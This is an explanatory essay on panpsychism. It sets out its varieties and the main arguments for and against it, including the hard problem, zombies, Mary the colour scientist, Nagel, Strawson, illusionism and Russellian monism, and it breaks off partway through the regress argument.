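# Panpsychism as an alternative to theism and physicalism in explaining mind and reasons

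## What does panpsychism claim, and what is it meant to explain?

Panpsychism is the view that consciousness is fundamental and exists throughout the natural world. "Fundamental" means that it does not consist in anything simpler, much as physicists treat an electron's charge as a basic property. Philosophers have defended versions of the view since ancient Greece. Most of its present defenders want to explain how conscious creatures such as humans and horses come to exist, and they think the usual explanations fail. A few, of whom the British philosopher Philip Goff is the best known, also hope that a conscious universe could account for purpose, which religious believers trace to God.

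These ambitions need separate arguments. A panpsychist account of human minds claims only that experience is fundamental. To explain purpose in a similar way, one has to add that value, reason or purpose is fundamental too, which is a much stronger claim.

### Experience without thought

Most of these philosophers use the American philosopher Thomas Nagel's definition of consciousness. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel (1974) proposed that a creature is conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that creature. Bats find their way by a kind of sonar unlike any human sense, so people cannot imagine a bat's experience from the inside, but hardly anyone doubts that bats have experiences. By "what it is like" Nagel meant how things are for the bat itself, not what its experience resembles. The definition does not require language, intelligence or self-awareness, so a creature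 that only ever felt a dull warmth would be conscious.

The word "panpsychism" comes from the Greek for "all" and for "soul" or "mind", and literally means that everything has a mind. Few panpsychists believe that. David Chalmers (2013), in *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism*, notes that they need not attribute minds to the number two, the Eiffel Tower or the city of Canberra. He defines panpsychism as the thesis that some fundamental physical entities are conscious, meaning all the members of some fundamental type, such as all photons. On this view, a rock has conscious parts but need not be conscious itself, just as a football crowd need not have an experience of its own.

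Critics often wrongly take panpsychism to imply that rocks are conscious. A post on the website Why Evolution Is True, *A BBC show on panpsychism once again shows that there's no "there" there* (2020), says Goff believes that atoms and rocks have a rudimentary consciousness, although its quotation from him opens with "the fundamental constituents of physical reality". Friendlier readers make a similar mistake. Above Goff's *The Case For Panpsychism* (2017), the magazine Philosophy Now printed a line saying he thinks everything has some degree of consciousness.

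"Panpsychism" now normally means the view that experience, rather than thought, is fundamental and everywhere, so it does not imply that electrons have hopes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* calls this view panexperientialism and distinguishes it from pancognitivism, which makes the same claim about thought. The ache in a burnt finger is an experience, while the belief that Budapest is the capital of Hungary is a thought, meaning an attitude to a proposition. Many philosophers doubt that even non-human animals have thoughts of that kind. Pancognitivism has had defenders, but analytic philosophers today take only the claim about experience seriously.

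Goff tries to make panpsychism seem less strange with the image of a fading light. Experience seems to get simpler from humans to horses to chickens. Further down, it may switch off altogether, or it may keep dimming through insects, plants and bacteria without ever quite going out, so that even electrons have some extremely slight experience. Chalmers expects a quark's experience to be much simpler than the experience of seeing red, and adds that nobody can say much more without a detailed panpsychist theory, which does not yet exist. Goff's image shows at most that the idea makes sense, and gives no evidence that electrons are conscious. Even if they are, their consciousness alone will not supply a cosmic purpose, because a thing that feels but cannot think does not recognise reasons or form plans.

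### Many small minds or one large one

Panpsychists disagree about which conscious things are the basic ones. Micropsychists think the basic ones are very small, perhaps particles, while cosmopsychists think there is only one, the universe as a whole. Both must explain how the basic consciousness relates to yours, and many use the notion of grounding to do so.

Grounding is non-causal explanation, in which one fact consists in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bill and his friends dancing and drinking at his house. There is a party there, and it consists in people doing those things rather than being a further thing they cause. Many micropsychists think a human mind is related to conscious particles as the party is to its guests. In their view, a toothache consists in a great many tiny experiences in the sufferer's brain, suitably arranged. Cosmopsychists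 who appeal to grounding reverse the order, holding that the toothache exists because of facts about what the whole universe experiences.

Cosmopsychism does not imply that the conscious universe is wise, or that it is God, as pantheism holds. The universe's experience might be too incoherent to amount to thinking. Goff's own version, agentive cosmopsychism, goes much further by claiming that the universe recognises and acts on reasons.

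### Physicalism, dualism and theism

Physicalists answer that minds come from matter, and that basic matter has no consciousness in it. They hold that the kind of facts physicists describe ground all other facts, including those about minds. Once the neurons are in place and working there is a mind, just as there is a party once enough people are dancing. Chalmers says that if God had made only the entities of physics, consciousness would have existed without any further act of creation. Physicalism appeals because it gives a simple, unified picture of the world, but it faces what Chalmers named the hard problem, which is that a complete account of the brain's mechanisms seems to leave open why any experience goes with them. The British philosopher Galen Strawson (2006) opposes physicalism in this usual sense, but in *Realistic Monism* he calls himself a "real physicalist" while arguing for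 panpsychism, because he counts experience as physical. He uses the spelling "physicSalism" for the belief that the terms of physics can capture the nature of everything concrete.

Dualists hold that the mental and the physical are distinct and both fundamental. Some believe in souls, or minds that are things in their own right. Others believe only in brains, but think that brains have non-physical properties as well as physical ones. According to Goff, believers in separate minds must say either that a soul descends from an immaterial realm at conception or that a mind pops into existence when life becomes complex enough. Panpsychists find both stories unattractive because each puts a sudden break into nature.

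A more serious objection to dualism rests on causal closure, the thesis that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. Suppose you touch a hot pan and pull your hand away. The heat and the state of your nervous system made nerves fire, which made muscles contract, which moved your arm. If the physical causes at each step were enough to bring about the next, there was nothing left for a non-physical pain to cause. A pain that consists in brain activity avoids this problem. Chalmers compares this to a billiard ball, whose motion we can explain by the ball that struck it or by the particles of that ball, without the two explanations competing. Dualists can concede that pain causes nothing, but then it looks like a coincidence that people's talk about their pains matches what they feel. Or they can deny closure, which most physicists would resist. The objection is strong but not final,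 because closure is a widely held view about how physics works that nobody has confirmed by following every particle through a living brain.

Chalmers presents panpsychism as a synthesis of dualism and physicalism. Panpsychists agree with dualists that consciousness does not reduce to anything without consciousness. Like physicalists, they hope to keep consciousness within the ordinary system of cause and effect.

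Theists believe that minds exist because an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good creator, distinct from the universe, made the universe and intended it to contain minds. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), excerpted in the journal Anthropoetics, Nagel describes theism as the hypothesis that the highest explanation of how things hang together is "intentional or purposive". Theism doesn't settle what a mind consists in. A theist might be a dualist who believes that God adds souls to bodies, or might believe that God made matter conscious from the start. Panpsychism and theism therefore conflict only when panpsychists also claim that a conscious universe removes the need to posit a creator. Goff claims something close to this in *Purposeful universe*. He thinks that a perfectly good creator would have had no right to allow the suffering in the world, and that a conscious universe with its own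 goals is a simpler hypothesis than a universe plus a supernatural designer.

### A short history

The nineteenth century was the high point of panpsychism in Western philosophy. The psychologists Gustav Fechner and Wilhelm Wundt held forms of it, and so did the philosophers Hermann Lotze, Josiah Royce and William James. Royce and Lotze thought that matter is at bottom a form of mind, from which panpsychism follows almost directly. The German Darwinist Ernst Haeckel took our evolutionary kinship with the rest of nature as evidence for panpsychism and ascribed mental properties to single cells. In the early twentieth century Alfred North Whitehead built the most ambitious panpsychist system, whose basic items are momentary events rather than lasting objects. From the 1930s interest fell away almost entirely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to the dominance of physicalism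 and to a general hostility to metaphysics that lasted until the 1970s. If so, panpsychism went out of fashion more than it was refuted, though James had already published powerful objections to the idea of building a mind out of "mind dust".

Nagel reopened the subject in 1979 by arguing that matter could not intelligibly produce minds unless basic matter had some non-physical properties. Chalmers treated panpsychism with sympathy in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). Strawson went further in a 2006 article, claiming that a physicalist who takes experience seriously has to be a panpsychist. The article drew seventeen commentaries in *Consciousness and Its Place in Nature*, according to the reviewer Leopold Stubenberg. Goff then brought the view to a wider public and, in *Why? The Purpose of the Universe* (2023), extended it from minds to cosmic purpose. Panpsychists remain a minority, though a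 growing one. In *Idealism and the Mind-Body Problem*, Chalmers recalls a saying from graduate school that one starts as a materialist, becomes a dualist, then a panpsychist, and ends up as an idealist. In 2019 Strawson described the theory as "newly popular" but said that many people still think it absurd, in a remark quoted in Closer To Truth's *Strawson's Panpsychism*.

### Three ways for a universe to be reasonless

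People sometimes complain that a universe without God would have no reason in it. They could mean that nothing would explain why the universe exists, or that there would be no normative reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of believing or doing something, as the pain of a burn counts in favour of cooling it. They could also mean that the universe would have no purpose, either a goal that it tends towards or one that someone made it for. A universe could have an explanation, normative reasons or a purpose without having the other two, as an example from the British philosopher Derek Parfit helps to show.

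Parfit (1998), in *Why anything?*, imagines a lifeless universe containing only some spherical iron stars. He uses it to make a point about probability, but it can be adapted. Suppose the highest law is that the least arbitrary possibility is the actual one, and that a lifeless universe of this sort is the least arbitrary possibility. Parfit calls a feature that settles how reality is in this way a Selector. The law would explain why the iron stars exist. But no one would live there to have reasons for acting, and the law, being impersonal, would have no aim.

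Without that law, the universe would merely happen to exist. If it contained a planet with an injured animal and a passer-by who could help, the passer-by would have a reason to help, even though the universe had neither an explanation nor a purpose. Parfit thinks that undeserved suffering must be bad, however the universe came about, and The New York Review of Books, discussing his later book *On What Matters*, stresses his conviction that there are objective values in a godless world. Philosophers who think that reasons depend on people's desires can also accept the case if the passer-by wants the animal to be well.

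In the variation with purpose alone, there is no animal or passer-by, and the stars move in the figures of a minuet, another example from Parfit. They do so because a basic law of nature favours whatever motions lead to that pattern. The universe then has a goal, though nothing explains why it exists or why it has such a law, and again nobody is there to have a reason. This is the most disputable of the three variations. In *The best books on Cosmic Purpose*, an interview with Nigel Warburton, Goff takes seriously the idea of a law with a goal built into it and no mind behind it, but he admits elsewhere that some people can make no sense of purpose without a mind. They might prefer to say that the stars have a direction. Even a real purpose need not be one that people could share. *Purpose in the Universe*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes the philosopher Tim Mulgan's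 view that the universe has a purpose to which human beings are irrelevant.

Micropsychism fills none of these gaps. Its defenders offer it to explain minds, and a universe of faintly conscious particles could still be unexplained and aimless. Agentive cosmopsychism is the version meant to account for purpose, since it holds that the universe itself has goals. It takes normative reasons for granted, because a universe that acts on reasons needs some reasons to act on. Panpsychists who want to account for normative reasons have to argue that value comes with experience, perhaps because of how pain feels, or treat value as a basic feature of nature alongside experience. Nagel's *Mind and Cosmos* goes in that direction. According to the London Review of Books' review, he wants an account in which consciousness, reason and value all arise naturally, without God or souls.

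No kind of panpsychism explains why there is a universe at all. Goff acknowledges that his theory postulates the consciousness of basic things without explaining it. Theists are not obviously better off, since, as Parfit argues in the first half of *Why anything?*, there could be no causal explanation of God's existence either. Everyone in the dispute may have to accept some brute fact, a fact without an explanation. The case for starting with conscious matter, rather than with matter that lacks any experience, as physicalists do, depends on whether such matter could have produced minds.

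## Why think that matter without experience could not produce minds?

Nearly everyone in this dispute agrees that brains strongly affect minds. A blow to the head or an anaesthetic can end a person's experience. Panpsychists doubt that describing the brain only in the terms of physics and neuroscience could explain experience. Many of them start from a distinction that Chalmers drew in the 1990s.

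### The hard problem

Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, separated several "easy" problems of consciousness from a hard one. The easy problems include how people tell stimuli apart, report their own mental states and focus their attention, and how sleep differs from waking. Chalmers called these problems easy because researchers know what a solution would look like, though he thought the details would probably take another century or two of difficult work. Each problem concerns a function, meaning a causal role in producing behaviour, and one explains a function by finding the mechanism that performs it.

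The hard problem is why any experience accompanies these functions. Suppose neuroscientists work out exactly how the visual system classifies light of a certain wavelength and how the person then comes to say "red". One can still ask why the person has a vivid sensation of red, or any sensation at all. Chalmers contrasts this with the gene. Once biologists had shown how DNA stores and passes on hereditary information, nobody could sensibly object that they had not explained how DNA is a gene, because being a gene just is doing that job. But one can sensibly object that a theory of colour classification leaves out the experience of colour.

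In 1990, Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed that oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz in the cerebral cortex are the basis of consciousness. Chalmers allows that this theory could explain binding, in which the brain combines an object's colour and shape after separate pathways have processed them, but he argues that it would not explain why anyone should experience the combined information. Koch himself suggested in an interview that researchers forget about subjective feelings for the time being, "for they may not have a scientific solution".

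Even complete data about the brain might not settle whether matter without experience could produce minds. *The Nature of Subjective Experience* (McLaughlin and Sobrado, 2026) discusses what would follow if neuroscientists found, for every kind of human experience, a brain state that people are in exactly when they have that experience. Brian McLaughlin, a physicalist, says the hard problem would remain and only become clearer, because one could still ask what explains the correlations. He adds that the discovery would be compatible with every current view on which experience is real. If he is right, physicalists, dualists and panpsychists could all accept the same brain science.

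### Zombies and a colour scientist

A physicalist could reply that an explanation of how matter without experience produces minds is merely hard to find. Two well-known arguments aim to show that no explanation in purely physical terms is possible.

One of them uses the philosopher's zombie, a creature with the same particles as you in the same arrangement, but with no experience. It screams and runs away if someone stabs it, yet it feels no pain. Hardly anyone thinks that zombies exist. Chalmers argues from the fact that one can conceive of them:

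1. One can conceive of a world that shares every microphysical truth with ours but in which nobody is conscious.
2. If one can conceive of such a world, it is possible.
3. If such a world is possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

Something is conceivable here if reasoning alone does not rule it out. A mile-high unicycle is conceivable, but a round square is not. Something is possible if, so to speak, God could have made it. The third step relies on grounding. If physical facts ground consciousness in the way that dancing and drinking ground a party, then a zombie is as impossible as a house full of people dancing and drinking without a party. If God could have made zombies, then after making the particles he had to do something more to give us experiences.

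The second step, from what is conceivable to what is possible, is the most disputed. Nobody could have discovered by reasoning alone that water is H2O, so it is in some sense conceivable that water is something else. Yet if water is H2O, it could not have been anything else. Chalmers admits that the step needs refining to handle such cases, which the American philosopher Saul Kripke made famous. The usual refinement is that people who think they are imagining water without H2O are imagining another liquid that looks and tastes like water, and such a liquid is possible. It is hard to say the same about pain, since anything that feels exactly like pain is pain.

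The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson published the knowledge argument in the 1980s. He imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learnt every physical fact about colour vision. She then leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato.

1. Before she leaves, Mary knows every physical truth about colour vision.
2. When she sees the tomato, she learns a new truth, about what it is like to see red.
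3. So at least one truth about experience is impossible to deduce from the physical truths.
4. If nobody could deduce a truth from the physical truths, the physical truths do not ground it.
5. So physicalism is false.

Jackson later gave up the argument. Sobrado recounts in the exchange with McLaughlin that Jackson now thinks experience simply represents the world around us, with no further felt quality for Mary to discover.

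Chalmers's *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism* describes both arguments as moving from an epistemic gap, a limit on what we can work out, to an ontological gap, a division in what exists. Physicalists can resist in two ways. They can deny the epistemic gap, claiming that zombies are inconceivable once one thinks clearly and that Mary could have worked out what red looks like. This seems to require that "pain" just means a state that makes people wince, complain and avoid things, which most philosophers find hard to believe. The more popular response is to accept the epistemic gap but deny that it shows anything about what exists.

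At most, the two arguments show that physical truths leave something out, which a dualist will say is a soul or an extra property of brains. Neither gives any reason to think that particles are conscious. To reach panpsychism, one also needs a view about where a creature's experience comes from.

### Nagel's four premises

Nagel's essay *Panpsychism* (1979) supplies such a view. Its argument has four premises:

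1. **Material composition.** A living organism is a complex material system with no immaterial parts, and any matter could become part of one.
2. **Realism.** Mental states such as fear and pain are real properties of the organism.
3. **No radical emergence.** Apart from its relations to other things, all the properties of a complex system derive from the properties of its parts and their effects on each other when combined.
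4. **Non-reduction.** Mental states are not physical properties, and physical properties alone do not imply them.

If all four are true, the parts of an organism must have some non-physical properties that produce mental states when combined in the right way. And if any matter could become part of an organism, all matter must have such properties. Nagel imagines, for example, someone bringing matter from another galaxy to earth and growing grass in it. A cow eats the grass, a pregnant woman drinks the cow's milk, and some of the matter ends up in her child's brain.

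The ban on radical emergence depends on Nagel's view that a cause makes its effect happen. Given what heat and water are, water at normal pressure has to boil once it gets hot enough. Similarly, a diamond's weight and crystal structure follow from its atoms and their arrangement. If chemists could not derive some property of diamonds from anything they knew about carbon, they should conclude that they had missed something about carbon, and Nagel draws the same conclusion about the matter in brains. Philosophers who think causation is only regular succession can disagree, because for them a reliable law linking a certain experience to a certain brain state would be a complete explanation. Nagel replies that causation would then be an illusion, which he does not believe, though he supports his view with examples and does not prove it.

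Nagel defends non-reduction by appealing to points of view. Scientists with quite different senses could understand the events in a human brain at least as well as we do, but they could not fully understand what those events are like for us. Nagel infers that no description such scientists could fully understand could imply a description of what an experience is like. He says a bodiless god could not expect to create a conscious being just by putting together particles that had only physical properties.

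Nagel doesn't think that zombies are possible, so his argument differs from the zombie argument, though the two may sound alike. In *Conceiving the Impossible and the Mind-Body Problem* (1998), he argues that the connection between body and mind only appears to be contingent, and that each necessitates the other. One can therefore accept his argument for panpsychism while rejecting the second step of Chalmers's.

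Nagel thinks realism might be the weakest premise. A mouse can be frightened, but he finds it odd to say that a little lump of matter is frightened. He keeps the premise because, if mice have no souls, he can't see what else the fear could belong to.

### Panpsychism or panprotopsychism

Even if we grant all four premises, the conclusion is weaker than the essay's title suggests. The conclusion is that matter has non-physical properties from which minds derive, and these need not be experiences. Nagel allows that they might be neither mental nor physical, and he expects that the components of a point of view would not have points of view themselves. The argument therefore supports only "panpsychism or panprotopsychism". Panprotopsychists believe that basic matter has properties that are not conscious but would make consciousness intelligible when combined.

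This definition is too broad, because every physicalist also thinks that minds come from something without a mind. Chalmers adds two conditions. The special properties must go beyond the structure that physicists describe, and someone who knew all about them must be able, in principle, to deduce what it is like to be the creature they make up. Ordinary physicalist theories fail at least one of these conditions.

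The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes panqualityism, which the philosopher Sam Coleman defends, as perhaps the most promising version of panprotopsychism. According to panqualityists, the qualities people experience, such as those involved in seeing colours, also exist in basic matter without anyone experiencing them. A quality comes to be experienced when it plays the right part in an organism's thinking. Panqualityists at least make a definite proposal, whereas most panprotopsychists can say nothing positive about the special properties they posit.

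Some philosophers, such as Double (1983) in *Nagel's Argument That Mental Properties Are Nonphysical*, reply to Nagel that if mental and non-mental things share some underlying properties, those properties may well be physical. Nagel uses "physical" for what scientists could infer from physical observations alone, and he thinks such observations would never justify positing a property that implied consciousness. The disagreement is therefore partly about the meaning of "physical". But physicalists who accept such hidden properties concede that matter as physicists describe it is not enough to produce a mind.

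Nagel's essay concludes that panpsychism belongs on the list of "mutually incompatible and hopelessly unacceptable solutions" to the mind-body problem. He later complained in *Mind and Cosmos* that the basic mental properties are "completely indescribable" (quoted in Thomas 2018, *Intelligibility All the Way Down*). Physicists can detect an electron's charge by its effects, but nobody can detect these properties in a single particle. Philosophers posit them only to explain consciousness, which is a weakness of the view.

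### Strawson on emergence

Strawson wants to rule out panprotopsychism and leave panpsychism as the only option. He starts with liquidity, the usual example of unproblematic emergence. A single water molecule is not liquid, but a great many together are. Strawson says getting a liquid from non-liquid molecules is as easy as getting a cricket team from eleven things that are not cricket teams. Anyone who knows how the molecules behave can understand how it happens. They slide past each other instead of locking into a lattice, and liquidity is just this sliding at the scale of many molecules. A few related concepts, such as shape, mass, charge and motion, are enough to explain it fully.

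He thinks no single set of ideas covers both experience and the matter without experience that it supposedly emerges from. If experience really emerges from something else, it must do so because of something about that other thing. Otherwise the emergence is brute and would be a miracle every time it happened. If such miracles were allowed, concrete objects might as well emerge from abstract ones.

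Strawson compares the emergence of experience from matter without experience to building an extended object out of points that have no size, which he thinks is absurd. The comparison is imperfect, because in standard geometry a line consists of points without length. Strawson replies that nothing concrete could exist at a mathematical point because there is no room for it, and he admits that he is relying on intuition.

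More surprising examples from physics do not obviously help his opponents. Leidenhag (2023), in *God, Consciousness and Conjunctive Explanations*, considers the fractional quantum Hall effect, in which a whole system's behaviour determines the properties of its parts. Nobody would have predicted this from the parts, but she points out that the result is still recognisably the same kind of thing as what produced it.

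An obvious objection is that some unknown neutral property might explain how matter without experience produces minds. If we knew about it, we might see how experience arises from unconscious matter as plainly as we see how a liquid arises from molecules. Strawson replies with a dilemma about the word "proto-experiential". If it means "not experiential, but just what experience needs", he says, the gap between matter and experience is as wide as before. If it means "already experiential, though quite unlike human experience", panpsychism is true. He adds that no really new properties appear when molecules form a liquid, so if experience arose in the same way, it must have been there all along.

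This last reply seems to fail, because the same reasoning would imply that liquidity was already present in single molecules, which Strawson denies. The dilemma is not decisive either, because it assumes that nothing non-experiential could be suited to producing experience, an assumption Strawson calls an "unargued intuition". Chalmers thinks we have good reason to believe that experience does not come from structure alone, but no equally good reason to believe that it cannot come from something neither structural nor experiential. The British philosopher Colin McGinn has suggested that human minds may be unable to grasp the properties that underlie consciousness.

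Strawson also argues from simplicity. We know that at least some matter involves experience, because we are made of it. He thinks we have no evidence that any matter wholly lacks experience, so he asks why anyone should assume that most of it does and then struggle to explain where experience comes from. This is a reason to prefer panpsychism, but it falls well short of showing that matter without experience could not produce minds. Strictly, his argument shows only that some basic things have experience, perhaps only the electrically charged ones. He extends the claim to all of them because he would "bet a lot" against such a deep division in nature. Goff has objected that panpsychists may need radical emergence too, to get from the experiences of particles to those of people.

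### Evolution and borderline cases

Some older arguments rely on the history of life. The English mathematician William Clifford argued in 1874 that evolution does not make enormous jumps, and that nobody can point to the place in our line of descent where something entirely different from physical facts came in. He concluded that even an amoeba has something "of the same nature with our own consciousness", though inconceivably simple. William James similarly argued that we should try every way of conceiving of consciousness that does not require something wholly new to have entered the universe.

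This argument is not very persuasive on its own. Nobody can point to the first bird either, but birds evolved from animals that were not birds, and we don't conclude that amoebas are birds to some slight degree. Small changes can lead from things that clearly lack a feature to things that clearly have it, as long as there are borderline cases in between. Clifford's argument therefore needs the further claim that consciousness has no borderline cases.

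According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goff argued for panpsychism in 2013 from the claim that consciousness has no borderline cases. A man with a little hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, but it is much harder to see how a creature could be neither clearly conscious nor clearly not. A faint or confused experience is still an experience, so it seems that either there is something it is like to be the creature or there is not. We can imagine a long series of things leading from a lifeless speck to a human being, each differing from the one before by the position of a single particle. If the first has no experience, the last does, and there are no borderline cases, then moving one particle somewhere in the series switches experience on. It seems arbitrary that such a tiny change should make this difference. The growth of an embryo raises the same difficulty,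 which disappears if experience was there from the start.

Michael Tye, an influential materialist for many years, changed his mind in 2021 on similar grounds. He now holds that "a key element of consciousness itself was always here". That makes him a panprotopsychist of a sort rather than a full panpsychist, so his argument leaves open the same two options as Nagel's.

A physicalist can deny that consciousness is all or nothing. Perhaps we fail to imagine borderline cases only because whenever we imagine an experience, we imagine a definite one. Alternatively, a physicalist can accept a sharp line and say that laws of nature sometimes have thresholds, even if they seem odd to us. It's also unclear that panpsychists escape the problem. They deny that every heap of conscious particles has a mind, so they too must say when in an embryo's growth a single new mind appears, and whether it does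 so all at once. The argument convinced Tye, who had strong professional reasons to resist it, but its premise about borderline cases remains hard to test.

### One state, two concepts

The most popular physicalist reply to all these arguments is the phenomenal concept strategy. A phenomenal concept is one you have by undergoing an experience, as when you think of a pain as "this feeling". According to the strategy, such a concept and a neuroscientific concept can refer to the same brain state even though you could not reason from one to the other. If so, zombies are conceivable but impossible, and Mary gets a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew.

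According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the collection *Panpsychism: Contemporary Perspectives*, McLaughlin answers Nagel by arguing that a gap between our descriptions of physical and conscious states is not evidence of a gap between the states themselves. Nagel's premise of non-reduction contains two claims, that mental states are not physical properties and that physical properties do not imply them. A physicalist like McLaughlin can accept that no one could deduce the feeling of pain from a description of neurons and still hold that the pain is a state of the neurons.

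In the 2026 exchange with Sobrado, McLaughlin explains why he finds identity the best account. If a certain brain state and a certain experience always occurred together, one might say that the brain state causes or constitutes the experience, or that a basic law of nature connects them. He finds such a law "enormously implausible" and prefers to say that there is only one state, under two concepts. He also avoids saying that the brain "gives rise to" experience, because that suggests two things and a mechanism between them. Sobrado responds that one might still ask why this brain state is conscious, even if the identity holds. The usual answer is that identities do not need explaining. Once chemists had good evidence that water is H2O, there was no further question of why H2O should be water.

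Panpsychists answer that the water case is different because physical facts don't let us work out what pain is in the way that they do for water. Given all the facts about H2O molecules, we can work out that they will fill lakes, boil when heated and quench thirst, and so that they are what we call water. Chalmers says that these physicalists need a brute necessity of a kind found nowhere else. A related complaint is that introspection seems to reveal what pain itself is, not just to let us refer to it. Robert Schroer defends physicalists against Chalmers's influential version of this complaint.

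Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, tries to refute the whole strategy with a dilemma. The strategy uses some feature of our psychology to explain why consciousness puzzles us. Either we can conceive of a physical duplicate of a human being without that feature, or we can't. If we can, physical truths don't explain the feature, and the physicalist faces a new gap in place of the old one. If we can't, zombies have the feature too. But zombies don't know what experience is like, so a feature they share with us can't explain how we know. A physicalist might reply that zombies lack our knowledge only because they lack experience, which is itself a physical state. Each side is then relying on the view it set out to defend. The strategy shows that physicalism is consistent with the gap, but it gives no reason, beyond the simplicity that McLaughlin cites, to identify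 experience with a physical state.

### Illusionism

Illusionists, of whom Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish are the best known, deny that experiences have phenomenal properties, meaning felt qualities over and above what the brain does. They accept that people have sensations in the sense that their brains detect damage, steer their bodies and produce reports. But, as Frankish puts it, we systematically misrepresent our experiences as having phenomenal properties. If illusionists are right, scientists need to explain only why brains produce the conviction that these properties exist, which looks like one of the easy problems.

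*What Is at Stake in Illusionism?* supports part of this case by arguing that if the physical description of a brain state is correct, the ordinary idea of a felt experience cannot also be correct as it stands. Conventional physicalists must therefore accept that experience as we conceive of it is an illusion, give up physicalism, or gamble on future physics. Supporters of the phenomenal concept strategy hope to avoid this choice.

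Strawson regards the denial of experience as "the strangest thing that has ever happened" in human thought. He argues that if you seem to be having a rich experience of a Beethoven quartet, then you are having one, because seeming to have experience is already having it. A headache that feels painful must involve pain, whereas a stick that looks bent in water may be straight. Dennett answered that by "seeming" he meant a kind of judgement, which need not involve any feeling, so a machine could judge that it had rich experiences and be wrong.

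Illusionism can be true only if seeming to be in pain is not itself something felt. Most people find it obvious that it is felt, but illusionists expect this, since their theory predicts a very strong conviction. This makes illusionism hard to refute by appealing to that conviction, but it does not make the theory likely. Accepting it means giving up what appears to be the most certain thing one knows for a simpler picture of matter. Illusionists also need to explain in detail how the brain produces the illusion.

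### Waiting for science

Other physicalists expect advances in brain science to close the gap. They point out that many educated people in the nineteenth century thought lifeless matter could never produce life, until biologists and chemists explained reproduction, growth and metabolism. They suggest that worries about consciousness may seem just as quaint in a hundred years.

Chalmers answers that explaining life always meant explaining functions, such as how organisms reproduce and adapt to their surroundings. Strawson imagines a machine that builds an exact copy of a child, atom by atom. Biologists could explain in great detail how the copy breathes and grows, but none of this would explain its experience. Strawson also notes that many people in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries already saw life and experience as different problems, since they had no trouble with the idea that animals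 were machines except in so far as they had experience.

These replies weaken the comparison with life, but they do not show that science will fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, attempts to explain consciousness in terms of what is not conscious have not produced "even the beginnings of an intelligible explanation". That is some evidence for trying something else, but not strong evidence, because Chalmers himself estimates that even the easy problems may take a century or two. Panpsychists add that future scientists need not assume that matter is unconscious. They could try to explain human experience in terms of simpler experience, which would also be a research programme, though it is undeveloped so far.

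### What a dualist can accept

Dualists can accept the hard problem, the zombie argument and the knowledge argument. Chalmers presents the zombie argument as the main argument for dualism. Dualists can also agree with Goff that consciousness has no borderline cases, and say that a soul arrives, or a law linking brains to experiences takes effect, at a precise moment.

Opponents of panpsychism have to resist Nagel's argument. Those who believe in souls reject its premise of material composition, that a person is made entirely of matter. Nagel thinks the difficulty then recurs in explaining how body and soul interact. If they really act on each other, he argues, either the body has properties suited to producing mental effects or the soul has properties that let bodies affect it, and in either case the two are not as different as dualists claimed. Otherwise, their states merely happen to correspond.

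Dualists who believe only in extra properties of brains can instead accept radical emergence. They hold that basic laws connect certain complex physical states with certain experiences. Strawson would call this a miracle, but that is unfair if a miracle is a violation of a law, because these experiences occur in accordance with laws. Leidenhag has a better objection. She compares explanations to jokes, which can open with something arbitrary, such as a panda walking into a bar, but can't end with something equally arbitrary. She thinks that panpsychists put the unexplained part at the beginning, where every theory has one, while believers in radical emergence put it at the end. The comparison is fair up to a point, but panpsychists begin with a very large assumption.

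Cutter, in *Against the Middle Ground*, argues that the usual arguments against physicalism actually support dualism. He thinks that anyone persuaded by the zombie argument should, on similar grounds, reject the idea that some hidden nature of matter accounts for consciousness. If so, panpsychists cannot use the zombie argument against physicalists and then ignore it when dualists use it against them. Their main advantage over dualists is the hope of explaining how pain can move an arm without interfering with the physical causes of the movement. To fulfill that hope, they must show how experience could belong to matter without being an additional force that physicists should have noticed.

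## Could experience be what matter is in itself?

Many panpsychists find a place for experience in matter by using an idea that the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Arthur Eddington put forward independently in 1927. Both argued that physicists tell us what matter does, but not what it is in itself. If they were right, experience might be what matter is in itself.

### What physicists leave out

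Goff (2018) points out in *Did the universe design itself?* that physicists characterise mass by what it disposes things to do, which is to attract other things and to resist acceleration. A loaded shopping trolley has more mass than an empty one, so it takes a harder push to get it moving. Physicists characterise charge in the same way. An electron has negative charge, so it tends to repel other electrons and attract positrons. Physicists can calculate these effects very precisely, but their theories don't describe what the electron is like apart from its effects, and their predictions don't depend on knowing this. A chess bishop moves diagonally whether it is wood or ivory, and Goff has compared doing physics to playing chess without knowing what the pieces are made of, in a passage that Aleksiev (2023) quotes in *Idealist Panpsychism and Spacetime Structure*.

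According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism*, a ball's roundness consists in spatial relations between its parts, so it is only more structure. This is a reply to the objection that physicists also describe shapes, and that roundness seems to belong to the ball itself. The reply goes back to Leibniz, who used it against Descartes's view that matter is nothing but extension in space.

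Russellian monists claim that physicists describe only the world's structure and how it changes, that further properties underlie this structure, and that these properties at least partly make up consciousness. Philosophers call the underlying properties categorical, meaning that there is more to them than what they dispose things to do. Russellian monists who are panprotopsychists think that the categorical properties of basic matter are not conscious, while those who are panpsychists think that they are experiences. On the panpsychist view, when one electron repels another, we are seeing what an extremely simple experience does.

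### Is there anything more than doing?

Many philosophers accept that physicists describe only structure and dispositions, but deny that anything underlies them. Dispositional essentialists hold that once you know everything an electron is disposed to do, you know everything about what it is. Russellian monists answer with the regress argument:

1. To understand a disposition, you have to know its manifestation, which is what happens when something exercises the disposition. You don't know what fragility is unless you know what breaking is.
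2. If all properties are dispositions, the manifestation of any disposition is a further disposition.
3. To understand that further disposition, you have to know its manifestation, which is another disposition, and so on for ever.
4. So in a world of pure dispositions, nobody could understand what any property is, not even an all-knowing being.

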